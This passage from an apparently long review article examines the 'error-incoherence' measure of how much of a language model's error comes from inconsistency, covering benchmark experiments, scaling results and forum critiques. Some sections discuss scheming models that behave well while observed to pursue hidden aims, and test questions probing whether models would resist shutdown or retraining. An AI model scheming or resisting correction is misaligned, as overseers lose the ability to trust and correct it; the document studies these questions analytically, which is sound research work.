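But capable systems also make consistent errors that serve no goal. A model that learned an outdated fact will repeat it in every run, and all of that error is bias. The post separates bias caused by a lack of ability from bias caused by a propensity to do the wrong thing, and says that only the latter resembles misalignment. Sohl-Dickstein found the contrast confusing, because a lack of ability can cause a tendency to behave in a certain way. He is right that the formula treats the two alike. That is also the weakness the critic had in mind,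 since bias includes ignorance as well as the pursuit of a wrong goal.

Another commenter observed that the best action is sometimes random. In rock-paper-scissors, an attentive opponent will soon beat a player who always chooses rock, but can't exploit one who chooses at random, picking each move a third of the time. If the target is one third for each move, this ideal player has no bias and a variance of 2/3, so its error-incoherence is exactly 1. The commenter added that a model without variation would be largely useless for creative writing.

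This objection doesn't undermine the results on exams, where each question has one right answer, or on coding tasks, where two different repairs both count as successes if they pass the tests. Sohl-Dickstein stressed in his reply that the measure ignores how consistent successful attempts are with one another. The objection matters more in negotiation, security or war, where unpredictability can be a skill. Researchers applying the measure there would have to score how well the agent did instead of comparing its moves.

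All versions of the ratio need a target, which Hägele and colleagues list among the limits of their framework. They chose exam answers, unit tests and mathematical functions because these have clear targets, and they avoided using another language model as a judge. When they let models answer questions about their own survival freely, there was no correct answer, so they could measure only variance and not bias. They used a separate program to turn each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then calculated how widely the 30 lists were spread. That spread could come from an ambiguous question or from indifference as easily as from confusion.

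The critic's post also complains that the paper assumes away scheming, in which a model behaves well while observed in order to pursue a hidden aim later. Sohl-Dickstein disagreed, writing that a schemer "maps cleanly" onto bias because it consistently brings about an outcome that people don't want. That is true if the runs include occasions when the schemer acts. During a test, it would give the right answers apart from unintentional mistakes, which could easily be inconsistent. The critic said in the discussion that such a model would look incoherent but friendly for as long as anyone was measuring it. The definition therefore does cover schemers, but a high benchmark score is no evidence that a model isn't one.

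### The dispute over the word "incoherence"

Much of the anger in the forum discussion was about the name. One commenter recalled the 1976 essay "Artificial Intelligence meets Natural Stupidity", a warning against naming software after something in the human mind and then announcing discoveries about the mind. The commenter thought the share of error that comes from variance has little or no connection with being an incoherent reasoner, or with how effective a superhuman AI would be.

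In the reply that proposed "cross-sample error-consistency", the team also agreed that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for alignment, especially for superintelligence. Sohl-Dickstein later apologised for the paper's accompanying blog post, which he said the team had put together much more hastily than the paper. The team revised the post to make clear that the measure tracks the share of a model's error that comes from variance, not how its total error changes with capability. Sohl-Dickstein did not withdraw the paper's argument, and replied that the critic's "take on the paper is incorrect".

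In their abstract for the ICLR machine learning conference, Hägele and colleagues use the term "error incoherence", which the current version of the paper hyphenates. The new name is better because it shows that the measure is about errors. It still doesn't show that the comparison is between runs, and some of the old meaning survives in the revised texts. For example, the blog post still introduces incoherence as "unpredictable, self-undermining behavior that doesn't optimize for any consistent objective" a few lines before it defines the ratio. The agent that settles on a new aim for each software repair could score high on the ratio without fitting that description.

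## Benchmark experiments on longer reasoning and longer action sequences

Hägele and colleagues used error-incoherence to test whether models fail less consistently when they reason for longer or take more actions. They found that models do, and call this their "most robust finding". Even *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critique of their paper, says they could honestly have reported that error-incoherence grows with task length. It is harder to say why it grows and whether length itself is a cause.

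The team ran the experiments in the summer of 2025 on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the openly available Qwen3 family. Stronger models have since replaced all of these reasoning models.

### The tasks and how the team measured length

The models worked on three kinds of task. GPQA is a multiple-choice exam of graduate-level science questions, with answers that are hard to find by web search. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bugs from open-source Python projects. An agent reads the bug report and works on a copy of the code through a plain command line, and the project's unit tests check its repair. Each model tried to repair every bug 30 times, making 15,000 attempts, each limited to 250 messages and one hour.

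The third kind was a set of questions about a model's own attitudes, for example whether it would mind being disconnected or would accept a change to its training objective. The team asked these questions both with and without answer options. When there were options, the target was the answer labelled safe in the question set. A model that said in every run that it would resist shutdown would therefore have a high bias.

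In the main experiment, the team measured the length of each model's runs without telling the model to work for a long or a short time. Length meant the number of tokens the model produced on the exam and attitude questions, and the number of actions it took on SWE-bench. The team averaged the length of each model's runs on each question, sorted the questions by that average, divided them into equal groups and calculated error-incoherence for each group.

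### What rose with length

On GPQA, error-incoherence was higher on questions where a model reasoned longer. The slope differed between model families but was nearly the same for Qwen3 models of all sizes. Bias and variance both increased with reasoning length, and variance increased faster. Hägele and colleagues plot these results as curves and describe the direction of the trend in the text, but not its size.

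Error-incoherence also rose with the number of actions on SWE-bench. It started lowest and rose most steeply for o3-mini, while o4-mini started higher and rose less. It also rose when the team measured length by all the tokens an agent wrote, or by its reasoning alone, instead of by its actions. But these measures don't capture the same thing in every model. The test software let Sonnet 4 reason only before its first action, so its reasoning length covers just the start of a run. o3-mini, which did badly overall, solved more bugs in the groups where it took more actions. The authors suggest it did better when it engaged more with the task.

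The results on safety attitudes are weaker. The main figure shows questions about survival instinct, where error-incoherence rose with reasoning length. An appendix covers other topics, but the authors left out the question sets that showed no noticeable trend and describe some of the remaining results as noisy. The abstract's claim that the pattern holds "across all tasks and frontier models we measure" is therefore too strong for this part of the study. The paper also includes a series of Sonnet 4's answers to a question about disconnection, in which the model switches between two options in almost every run. This example isn't typical, since the authors say they chose it because its variance was among the highest in the dataset.

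Without answer options there is no target, so the team could measure only how widely the 30 answers to each question varied in meaning, not error-incoherence. With a few exceptions, this spread grew with reasoning length. This doesn't show that the models' errors became more inconsistent. A question that takes longer to think about may have more reasonable answers, and a model could give 30 differently worded answers that were all safe.

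### Harder questions take longer

Models were less accurate on the questions they reasoned about longest, so grouping questions by reasoning length also groups them roughly by difficulty, as Hägele and colleagues acknowledge. Human difficulty labels for the GPQA questions were poor predictors of how long models reasoned. But models from different companies tended to reason longest about the same questions, so something about the questions must have affected reasoning length.

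Newer models show the same pattern. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) tested two versions of GPT-5.6 on decisions that arise partway through long projects. Both models reasoned longest about the decisions that depended on the largest amount of later work, and they also got these wrong most often.

Hägele and colleagues reply that it is still important to know that errors on complex tasks are less consistent, even if this is unsurprising. They are partly right, because a company that gives an agent harder work will want to know what its failures will look like, whatever the cause. But if difficulty explains the whole trend, working for a long time on an easy task would not make an agent more likely to fail erratically.

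More mistakes of the same kind would have lowered error-incoherence, the variance share of error, which is the opposite of what the team found. Imran, the commenter who suggested that the result was trivial, expected this share to grow simply because models make more mistakes on complex tasks. But if every wrong run gives the same answer, error-incoherence is $1-p$, where $p$ is the share of runs that are wrong. A model that is wrong 10% of the time on every easy question and 50% of the time on every hard one would therefore go from 0.90 to 0.50. If the wrong answers are instead spread evenly over three options, error-incoherence is $1-\tfrac{2}{3}p$, which also falls as mistakes become more common.

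The ratio can rise along with the error rate only if the kind of mistake also changes. Wrong answers might spread over more options as questions get harder. Or the few errors on easy questions might come mostly from questions the model always gets wrong, while the errors on hard questions come from many questions it gets wrong only sometimes.

Some indirect evidence supports the second possibility. *Adaptive Look, Flexible Thought* (2026) sorted 8,230 responses to questions about images by what had gone wrong. When a model misread the image or lacked a fact, its reasoning was about as long as in correct answers, but it was much longer when the reasoning itself had failed. A model that lacks a fact will probably lack it in every run, whereas a slip in a long calculation may not happen twice. If so, short failures would be more consistent than long ones, though the study did not check this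 by repeating the questions.

### Wrong answer keys and faulty tests

The answer key can also be wrong, although Hägele and colleagues assume it never is. If a model gives the correct answer to a question with a wrong key in every run, it is marked wrong each time, and the formula counts the whole error as bias.

This can distort the trend as well as the overall level, because mistakes in the answer key matter most where the model makes few of its own. Suppose a model gets each of 100 easy questions wrong in 2% of runs and each of 100 hard ones wrong in 40%, and that whenever it misses a given question it gives the same wrong answer. Suppose also that the key is wrong for three questions in each group, so the model is marked wrong on them in every run.

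| | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Error-incoherence with a perfect key | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| Error-incoherence with three wrong keys | 0.38 | 0.56 |

These numbers are invented, but they show that a few wrong answer keys can turn a falling trend into a rising one. A few facts the model has learned wrongly would do the same. Interpreting the slope on GPQA would require checking the questions that models always get wrong after little reasoning.

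Software tests can cause the same problem. If a unit test requires a particular function name that isn't in the bug report, it will reject good repairs in every run. The agent may also finish quickly, because the bug appears to be fixed.

Tasks that no agent ever solves are a natural place to look for faulty tests. Mehta (2026), in *Confident and Wrong*, gave 50 SWE-bench Verified bugs to four models, five times each, and found eight that no model fixed in any attempt. Mehta calls these interpretation traps, because the obvious reading of the bug report leads away from the correct fix. A faulty test could also make every attempt fail, so someone has to read the test and decide whether the rejected fixes were correct.

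### Long and short runs of the same question

To control for difficulty, Hägele and colleagues also compared runs of the same question. They split each GPQA question's runs at the median reasoning length, put the shorter runs in one group and the longer runs in another, and calculated error-incoherence for each group. They did the same with the number of actions on SWE-bench. Every question contributes about equally to both groups, so neither group has harder questions than the other.

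Longer and shorter runs had similar accuracy, but the longer runs had substantially higher error-incoherence on both benchmarks. This is the study's best evidence that length has an effect beyond that of difficulty. Wrong answer keys can't easily explain the difference either, because they lower the scores of long and short runs equally.

Under the formula, this can happen in only one way on SWE-bench. A unit test either passes or fails, so errors can't spread over more options. If the long runs fail as many tests in total but have a higher variance, their failures must be less concentrated on particular tests. For example, one test might always pass in the short runs and another always fail, while in the long runs each passes half the time. Half of all results are failures in both cases, but error-incoherence is 0 for the short runs and 0.5 for the long ones. The long runs depart from the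 agent's usual result more often than the short runs do, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse.

The extra steps don't necessarily cause the departures. An agent might open an unusual file at the start, which leads it to take a longer route and make a different repair. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), Bjarnason and colleagues ran six agent configurations ten times each on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Runs of the same configuration on the same task began to diverge within the first few percent of their tokens. If the outcome often depends on such early differences, a run's length may reflect an unusual route rather than cause the different outcome.

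The message and time limits may also contribute, because a run that reaches either one counts as if the agent had changed nothing. Runs that hit the message limit are all among the longer ones. If the limit stops only some of the longer runs, it adds variation that has little to do with the agent's decisions. The size of this effect depends on how many runs hit the limit.

The design of the exam questions could also explain why longer runs end in more varied answers. A short argument may plausibly support only one or two of the options, while a long argument can be made for nearly any of them. In a physics question, for example, a standard formula might lead quickly to option B. A longer derivation involves several approximations, and different choices among them could lead to A, C or D. Answers would then vary more in long runs even if a person or a quite different model were answering.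 Comparing runs of the same question doesn't rule this out.

This explanation matters little for predicting failures, since longer runs would still be less consistent. It matters more for the hot mess hypothesis, which is about AI systems rather than exam questions. One test would be to have people answer the same questions and see whether their longer attempts are also less consistent. Another would be to make the models think for longer and see whether their errors become less consistent.

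### Giving models more time to think

Hägele and colleagues did something close to the second test, using a setting that controls how much a model reasons. OpenAI's models offer low, medium and high effort. For Sonnet 4, the team set reasoning budgets from about 1,000 to 16,000 tokens.

Larger reasoning budgets improved accuracy on GPQA and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. If longer reasoning always made answers vary more, larger budgets should have increased that variation. A model's naturally longer runs had higher error-incoherence than its shorter ones, and this difference was much larger than the effect of the budget.

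For error-incoherence to fall even slightly, the extra reasoning must have removed scattered errors and left many of the fixed ones in place. If a model became more accurate by the same amount on every question, its error-incoherence would rise, because $1-p$ goes up as the failure rate $p$ goes down. The model in the earlier example always fails ten questions and fails another hundred in 10% of runs, for a ratio of 0.45. If more reasoning halves the occasional failures and leaves the ten fixed ones unchanged, the ratio falls to 0.32.

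The team suspects that larger budgets give models more chance to notice and correct mistakes. It looked for signs of this by counting how often the Qwen3 models wrote "Wait" in their reasoning, since the word often comes just before a correction. The count had no clear relation to error-incoherence on GPQA. On MMLU, a broader general-knowledge exam, models that wrote "Wait" more often on a question were less consistent in their errors. The explanation therefore remains a guess, and OpenAI and Anthropic haven't published how their budget settings work.

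More forceful methods can have the opposite effect. Ghosal and colleagues, whose work Hägele and colleagues discuss, inserted the word "Wait" to make models continue past the point where they would have stopped. The models' answers became more varied and less accurate. A budget setting lets a model continue while it still has something to work out, whereas an inserted word makes it reopen a question it has already settled. Neither experiment shows what happens when a model chooses to continue for a long time because it is stuck, which is probably the most common case in practice.

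The effect of a reasoning budget may also have changed since 2025. In *The Tasteful Agent*, going from the lowest to the highest effort setting lowered the accuracy of GPT-5.6 Sol by 0.2 percentage points and raised that of GPT-5.6 Luna by 2.2 points. The decisive evidence in those tasks appeared only in later work, so the models may have had little to gain by thinking harder. But this is another case in which models reasoned longest where they did worst, and raising the effort setting did not clearly lower their accuracy, as that pattern might suggest it would.

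### Averaging several answers

Averaging repeated answers can cancel out inconsistent errors. To measure this, the team collected 320 answers from o4-mini to every GPQA question, each giving a probability for every option. It averaged the answers in groups of 1 to 32 and treated each average as a single answer. For each group size, it compared ten groups with no answers in common.

The variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, while the bias in the squared-error form stayed the same. This follows mathematically when answers are independent, so the result confirms that the measurements work rather than showing something new about o4-mini. For example, if a model's squared bias is 0.34 and its variance is 0.66, averaging 32 answers reduces the variance to about 0.02 and error-incoherence from 0.66 to about 0.06. The total error falls from 1.00 to 0.36, nearly all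 of it systematic.

Voting is more common in practice, and its benefits are limited for the same reason. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, found that reasoning models gained only about one percentage point on a mathematics benchmark when they voted over eight answers instead of giving one. They were already right about 95% of the time, so this was about a quarter of the possible improvement. Voting can also lower accuracy. Althoubi cites work by Bahuguna in which it did so on 57% of the questions in a hard part of GPQA for one model and 66% for another. If a model reaches the right answer in two runs out of five and the same wrong answer in the other three, a large enough vote will almost always choose the wrong one.

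Averaging several attempts is also a problem for agents, because it can't reverse an action such as deleting a customer's records. Hägele and colleagues therefore consider the method impractical for most real-world actions. Software is a partial exception, since a company can try several repairs on separate copies of the code and keep the best, though it still needs a reliable way to identify which one that is.

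### Do wrong answers agree more with reasoning switched on?

Althoubi's main experiment seems at first to contradict the finding about length. Each Qwen3 model can answer with or without writing out its reasoning, using the same trained network. Althoubi ran two of these models on five benchmarks, with eight attempts at each question in each mode, and measured how often two randomly drawn wrong answers to the same question were identical.

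Wrong answers matched more often with reasoning switched on in all ten comparisons. In the part of GPQA that Althoubi used, the probability of a match rose from 0.65 to 0.77 for the smaller model and from 0.61 to 0.74 for the larger one. Reasoning also makes a model more accurate, so the two modes fail on different sets of questions. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison using only questions that each mode had got wrong at least twice. In the nine comparisons with enough of these questions, wrong answers still matched more often with reasoning on.

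Both results can be true because the studies measured different things. Error-incoherence includes switching between right and wrong answers, while Althoubi's measure covers only wrong answers. If a model gives the right answer in 60% of its runs and the same wrong answer in the other 40%, it gets the highest possible score for agreement. Yet its error-incoherence is 0.60, higher than that of a model that picks among four options at random. Althoubi also compared reasoning with no reasoning, while Hägele and colleagues compared more reasoning with less.

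Althoubi's result still limits what one can conclude from high error-incoherence. A model that often repeats one mistake but sometimes avoids it can have the same error-incoherence as a model whose mistakes vary widely. The difference matters to a company trying to fix the model, because its engineers can find and study a recurring mistake.

### Evidence from newer models

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have repeated the length experiments on models released in 2026. The closest study is Mehta's on coding agents, which tested GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the older Llama 4 Maverick. Each model tried each of 50 bugs five times, and for most bugs either all five attempts succeeded or all five failed.

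GPT-5 failed in 139 of its 250 attempts, and 95 of those failures came from 19 bugs that it never fixed. If each attempt is scored as a success or a failure, GPT-5's error-incoherence was at most about 0.25. That figure isn't directly comparable with those of Hägele and colleagues, who scored individual unit tests and made six times as many attempts at each bug, but it shows that a capable agent's failures on this benchmark can be mostly consistent.

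Mehta goes further and says that the agents rebuilt the same wrong repair each time. The evidence is that failed repairs of one bug resembled each other much more than they resembled repairs of unrelated bugs. This is weak evidence, because any two attempts at the same bug are likely to change the same part of the same file. The text of GPT-5's failed repairs overlapped by 0.27, where 1 means identical, so the repairs could still have varied a good deal.

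The study offers weak evidence that length matters in the way Hägele and colleagues describe. Bugs on which a model submitted five wrong repairs tended to have shorter runs, with a correlation of −0.26. But this figure combines all four models, whose runs differ greatly in length. GPT-5 took about 10 steps per run and often failed consistently, while Gemini took almost 80 and rarely submitted five wrong repairs for the same bug. Some of the correlation may therefore reflect differences between the models rather than between short and long runs.

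On another benchmark, failures were much less consistent. *AgentLens* (2026) ran the model GLM-5.1 five times on each of 32 coding scenarios. The model passed 15 every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16. Mixed results were to be expected, because *AgentLens* deliberately used a model that could complete many of the scenarios but not reliably. How consistent an agent's failures look depends heavily on how well the benchmark's difficulty matches the agent's ability, so it is risky to compare error-incoherence values from different studies, even when they use the same formula.

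Other researchers are trying to separate these influences. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) compares 19 agents on the same 500 SWE-bench Verified bugs, which controls for difficulty but provides only about one attempt per agent on each bug. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (November 2026) proposes collecting repeated runs of recent models on several benchmarks to distinguish failures caused by hard tasks, weak models and bad luck.

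Anyone who repeats the length experiments will also have to check whether long and short runs are still equally accurate. In *HyperLogic* (2026), a test of logical reasoning in Chinese, Claude Opus 5 typically wrote about 73,000 tokens when it solved one of the hardest problems and fewer than 10,000 when it failed. Four other models also reasoned longer when they were right about hard problems, but on easy problems they reasoned longer when they were wrong. These comparisons are between different problems, so they don't show whether a model's longer attempts at the same problem succeed more often. If they do, the longer attempts could have higher error-incoherence just because they contain fewer errors.

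## Experiments on larger models and on a model trained to imitate an optimizer

Hägele and colleagues also studied what happens when the task stays the same and the model improves. They gave identical questions to models with different numbers of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, treating size as an imperfect proxy for intelligence. As models grew, error-incoherence fell on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones. The researchers describe that rise as noisy.

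### Three model families on two exams

The main comparison uses the Qwen3 models because they share one architecture and can all reason at length. The largest has 32 billion parameters. The team sorted 5,700 questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, into five equal groups by how long the largest model reasoned about them. Accuracy fell from group to group as reasoning grew longer, so the team treated the group with the longest reasoning as the hardest.

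Larger models did better in every group, and accuracy improved fastest on the hardest questions. Bias fell with model size at about the same rate in every group. Variance fell quickly on easy questions, but on the hardest ones it fell more slowly than bias. The pattern was the same on GPQA, the science exam. On both exams, reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did.

The team repeated the experiment with Gemma 3 and Llama 3, which don't reason at length unless prompted to. On the hardest MMLU questions, error-incoherence rose with size for Gemma 3 but not for Llama 3. These results deserve less weight because the models sometimes wrote answers that the grading program couldn't read. The team recorded each such answer as an equal probability for every option. In the logarithmic form of the measure, that counts as an error of about 1.4, while a wrong letter counts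 as about 27.6, so an unreadable answer scores better than a wrong one. If the rate of unreadable answers differs between small and large models, this could shift the trend in either direction.

The grouping may also exaggerate the contrast between easy and hard questions. The team classed questions as harder the longer the largest model reasoned about them, and a model tends to be less consistent on the questions it reasons about longest. Even if size had no effect, the largest model could therefore look less consistent than the smaller models on the hardest questions and more consistent on the easiest. Reasoning lengths correlate across the Qwen3 models, which limits the problem but doesn't remove it. Sorting the questions by the smallest model's reasoning length instead would be a simple check.

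### How both kinds of error can fall while the ratio rises

The total error of language models usually falls with size along a power law, which means that each tenfold increase in size cuts the error by the same factor. Hägele and colleagues fitted separate power laws to bias and variance. If squared bias shrinks like $N^{-a}$ and variance like $N^{-b}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters, then

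$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{1}{1 + k\,N^{-(a-b)}},$$

where $k$ is the ratio of squared bias to variance that the fitted curves give at $N=1$. When $a$ is larger than $b$, bias shrinks faster and the ratio climbs towards 1, although both kinds of error are disappearing. If the two power laws held indefinitely, nearly all the remaining error of a very large model would be variance.

For example, suppose two models take the same exam of 100 hard questions. Each model always gives the same wrong answer to some of the questions. On each of the others, it usually answers correctly but sometimes gives one particular wrong answer.

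| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions it always gets wrong | 40 | 10 |
| Questions it usually gets right | 60, in 70% of runs | 90, in 90% of runs |
| Bias | 40 | 10 |
| Variance | 18 | 9 |
| Error-incoherence | 0.31 | 0.47 |
| Answers that differ from the model's usual one | 18% | 9% |

The table uses the logarithmic form, with the penalty for one wrong letter as the unit. The squared-error form gives 0.22 and 0.43. The large model is better in every respect and changes its answer half as often. Its error-incoherence is higher only because it has learned to answer most of the questions that the small model always got wrong.

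On easy questions, a few wrong answer keys can produce the opposite trend with size, just as they can distort the trend with length. If three of 100 keys are wrong, a small model that answers the other 97 questions correctly in 90% of runs scores 0.76, while a large model that does so in 99% of runs scores 0.24. It would take a question-by-question check to tell whether this happened on MMLU, but either trend can occur without a change in how goal-directed the models are.

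### The dispute over what the results show

According to the paper's abstract, the effect of model size depends on the experiment, and "in several settings, larger, more capable models are more incoherent than smaller models". RobertM calls this selective emphasis in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*. He reads most of the experiments as showing that coherence stayed the same or increased with size. He points out that Gemma 3's error-incoherence falls with size in four of the five question groups and rises slightly only in the hardest, and he thinks the upward slopes for Qwen3 look like noise.

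RobertM's original claim was stronger: he wrote that coherence increased with model size in almost every experiment. David Johnston, a commenter, objected that the comparisons between commercial models were mixed. Claude Sonnet 4 was more consistent than OpenAI's models on some tasks and less on others, and on one set of questions it was more consistent than the larger Opus 4. RobertM softened the sentence but kept his criticism.

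Sohl-Dickstein replied that the answer depends on how one weighs the experiments. Of the three settings in the paper's summary figure, two show a clear rise in error-incoherence with intelligence, and the third, language models on MMLU, shows mixed results. But one of the first two is the 2023 survey, whose raters never looked at errors, and the other is an artificial task for very small models. Only the MMLU result comes from measuring language models on questions people might ask them.

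Sohl-Dickstein takes the experiments to show only that greater intelligence does not consistently make errors on a fixed task more coherent, which is a more modest claim than the abstract's. The evidence supports this, as does the revised blog post, in which Hägele and colleagues call the relationship "inconsistent". Sohl-Dickstein then combines this with the finding about length to predict that models' errors in use will become less coherent if size doesn't reliably help and smarter models take on longer tasks. This prediction is about both the models and the tasks people will choose for them.

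Besides size, reinforcement learning can also make a model more capable. The reasoning versions of Qwen3 gain more accuracy from each increase in size than the non-reasoning versions, which suggests that size and reinforcement learning strengthen each other's effects. The team reported this comparison for accuracy but not for error-incoherence, so it doesn't show how more reinforcement learning would change the mix of errors in a model of a given size.

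### Other measures on the same answers

Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, went back to the raw answers from the three open families and calculated four more common measures of consistency:

- the entropy of a model's answers to a question, which is zero if it always answers alike and grows as its answers spread out;
- self-disagreement, the chance that two answers to the same question differ;
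- the flip rate, the share of answers that differ from the model's most common one;
- the lapse rate, how often the model misses a question that it usually gets right.

On the hardest fifth of MMLU, all four measures were lower for the largest model than for the smallest in every family. The same was true on all of GPQA and on its hardest fifth. On the hardest MMLU questions, however, error-incoherence was higher for the largest Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models than for the smallest.

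Graham and colleagues trace the conflict to the logarithmic form, which treats the model's most common answer almost as if it were its only one. Summed over an exam of single-letter answers, error-incoherence comes out as roughly

$$\frac{\text{answers that differ from the model's most common answer}}{\text{answers that are wrong}}.$$

A question that a model always gets wrong in the same way adds to the denominator of this fraction but not the numerator, so such questions lower a weak model's score. When a stronger model has learned to answer them, they no longer add to the denominator, and its score can rise even if its answers vary less.

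Both findings can be true because they are based on different measures. In the table of invented models above, the flip rate falls from 18% to 9% while error-incoherence rises from 0.31 to 0.47. Graham's measures describe all of a model's answers, and three of the four don't use the answer key. A model that is always right has zero entropy, so some of the decline must come from better accuracy. The decline doesn't show whether the remaining errors are alike. Error-incoherence describes errors, but it also changes with accuracy, for the reasons Graham and colleagues give.

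A better test would measure how often each model's wrong answers to the same question match, using only questions that both the small and the large model sometimes miss. Althoubi's results come close to this test and slightly favor the hot mess hypothesis. With reasoning on, the larger Qwen3 model's wrong answers on GPQA matched slightly less often than the smaller one's, though the two models missed different questions.

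The reanalysis is probably the more useful result for a company choosing between models, because it shows that the larger models behave more predictably overall. But it is less damaging to the original paper than Graham and colleagues suggest. They describe the paper as claiming that coherence degrades with model size, whereas its abstract makes that claim only for some settings. Their reanalysis also covers only the open models' multiple-choice answers, leaving out the coding agents and the experiment in which incoherence rose most clearly with model size.

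### Training a small network to imitate an optimizer

Benchmarks don't reveal a model's objective, so Hägele and colleagues built a task with an exactly known objective. They trained small transformers, the type of network used in language models, to copy a simple optimizer step by step. This let them test whether a model learns what to optimize before or after it becomes good at optimizing.

The optimizer walks downhill on the function

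$$f(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}(x-b)^{\top}A\,(x-b),$$

where $x$ is a position given by four numbers, $b$ is the lowest point and the matrix $A$ sets the shape of the slopes. In two dimensions this would be a long, narrow valley. The team chose an $A$ for which the ground curves 50 times as sharply in the steepest direction as in the gentlest. At each step the optimizer moves a distance of 0.005 in the direction in which the ground falls fastest, a method called steepest descent.

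The team recorded 20,000 walks of 4,096 steps from random starting points, which gave about 80 million pairs of a position and the step taken from it. It wrote the pairs as strings of digits and trained transformers with about 47,000 to 5 million parameters to predict each next digit, much as a language model learns to predict text. During training, the models always saw correct positions.

The team tested each model from 4,096 starting points, with 2,048 steps from each. They added each predicted step to the current position and gave the model the result as its next input, so a small early error could lead the model to positions where its later predictions were worse.

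The larger models followed the true path for longer, and the largest almost matched it. Bias and variance both fell with size, but bias fell much faster. Within a walk, error-incoherence rose with the number of steps for every model. It levelled off sooner in the small models because they eventually lost the path and stopped making progress, which reduced their variance. The paper concludes that models learn the right objective before they become reliable optimizers.

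Johnston explained in the discussion why this order would matter. An influential argument for catastrophic misalignment holds that capabilities generalise further than alignment. On this view, training makes a model good at achieving things in general but leaves open what it will try to achieve. Such a model would fail consistently, because it would be competent at pursuing whatever goal it had. If models instead learn the target before they become competent at pursuing it, that is evidence against the argument, though Johnston considered this evidence extremely weak.

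### What varies when nothing is random

In this experiment, the software always chose the most likely digit (greedy decoding), and the model's only input was its current position. Repeated runs from the same start would therefore follow the same path and have no variance.

The variance here has to come from the differences between the 4,096 starting points. Measuring how much the model's end points vary across different starting points is closer to comparing answers to different questions than to comparing repeated attempts at the same task, which is what variance measured on the benchmarks.

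In a one-dimensional version of the task, a model that always stops 0.1 short of the lowest point, at 0, would end at −0.1 if it started on the left and at +0.1 if it started on the right. With equal numbers of starts on each side, the average endpoint would be right, so the bias would be zero and the error-incoherence would be 1. Yet the model would be making the same mistake every time, and anyone who knew where it started could predict where it would stop.

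The optimizer that the models copy has a similar quirk. Every step is 0.005 long, so it can't settle at the lowest point and keeps stepping back and forth across it. A perfect copy would end up slightly to one side or the other depending on where it began. If those endpoints balanced out, nearly all of its tiny remaining error would count as variance. This could explain part of the rise in error-incoherence with model size, though how much depends on how close the largest models got. Repeating the experiment with steps that shrink near the lowest point would show whether the effect matters.

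RobertM applies his distinction between inability and propensity here, arguing that a small model has high bias because it can't follow the path, not because it tends towards something else. The experiment's design supports him, since every walk in the training data heads for the same lowest point and a model had no rival goal to learn. The finding that larger models lose bias faster then means they become able to reach the target. Since that is also a kind of competence, the finding is hard to read as a race between learning a goal and learning to pursue one.

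Endpoints alone can't fully settle whether a model's failures are goal-directed. If the model reaches the same wrong point from many starts, it behaves as though that point were its target. Researchers could push it away from the point in several directions and see whether it returns. Even if it did, a network that drifts back to one spot in a four-dimensional valley would be a poor stand-in for an agent that finds new routes to its goal when people block the old ones.

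Sohl-Dickstein defends the use of such toy systems by pointing out that scaling laws for total error have often carried over from small networks to large ones. He expects measured trends in bias and variance to predict the errors of superintelligent systems better than thought experiments do. But the evidence he cites concerns total error on a given kind of task. In this experiment, the split between bias and variance depends on the choice of starting points, and the trend was much less clear when the team measured real language models.

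### Are optimizers harder to build than other useful systems?

Hägele and colleagues offer two theoretical reasons to expect error-incoherence to rise, though they did not investigate why it does. The first is that a language model is a dynamical system, meaning that its next state follows from its present state by some rule. Systems that optimize a fixed objective have "measure zero" among all possible dynamical systems, so a system picked at random would have zero probability of being one. In the blog post, they add that the number of constraints needed to guarantee steady progress towards a goal often grows exponentially with the number of dimensions in which the system can move.

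As Claude Opus 4.5 replied, the same is true of systems that write grammatical English, and training still produces them. Training repeatedly changes a model in whatever direction improves its score, rather than picking one at random. Sohl-Dickstein accepts the comparison and says it was his point, because developers have to work hard for almost every useful property. But an argument that applies so broadly gives little reason to doubt that training will produce a particular property, such as goal-directedness. Predicting which kind of error will dominate requires knowing whether training more easily produces steady pursuit of a goal or the right goal, and counting possible systems doesn't help with that.

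RobertM thinks companies are making exactly the effort required, since they want systems that solve very hard problems over long periods. Sohl-Dickstein answers that RobertM is confusing the amount of error with its composition. A model trained to zero error would be a perfect optimizer and perfectly aligned with its training objective. He thinks companies are reducing total error without putting meaningful pressure on how the remaining error divides into bias and variance.

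The pressure may not be neutral, because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever the model did in its successful attempts. Training can build on a model's successes if it solves a problem in three runs out of ten, but has nothing to reward if the model fails the same way all ten times. Scattered errors should therefore disappear before fixed ones, which would lower error-incoherence. The size comparisons can't test this because they don't track one model through training.

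The authors' other reason is that variance builds up over a series of actions unless something corrects it, and that an agent often can't undo what it has done in the world. This is true, but bias builds up too. Suppose each step adds a random error with variance $s^2$ and a systematic error $m$ that always points the same way. After $n$ steps without correction, the variance is $ns^2$ and the squared bias is $n^2m^2$, so

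$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{s^2}{s^2 + n\,m^2}.$$

With $s = 1$ and $m = 0.1$, this falls from 0.91 after ten steps to 0.50 after 100 and 0.09 after 1,000, because random errors partly cancel while systematic ones add up. In this simple model, accumulating errors make long runs fail more consistently, the reverse of what the team measured on the benchmarks. Accumulation can explain their result only if the errors at different steps share little direction, or if something limits the drift.

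If the agent removes a tenth of its accumulated deviation at every step, for instance by running tests and fixing some of the problems they reveal, the variance levels off at about 5.3 and the squared bias at 1. Error-incoherence then settles at 0.84. The total error is far smaller than after 1,000 uncorrected steps, and most of it is variance, because checking against a known target removes steady drift more effectively than fresh noise.

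## What happens when agents work for hours or thousands of steps

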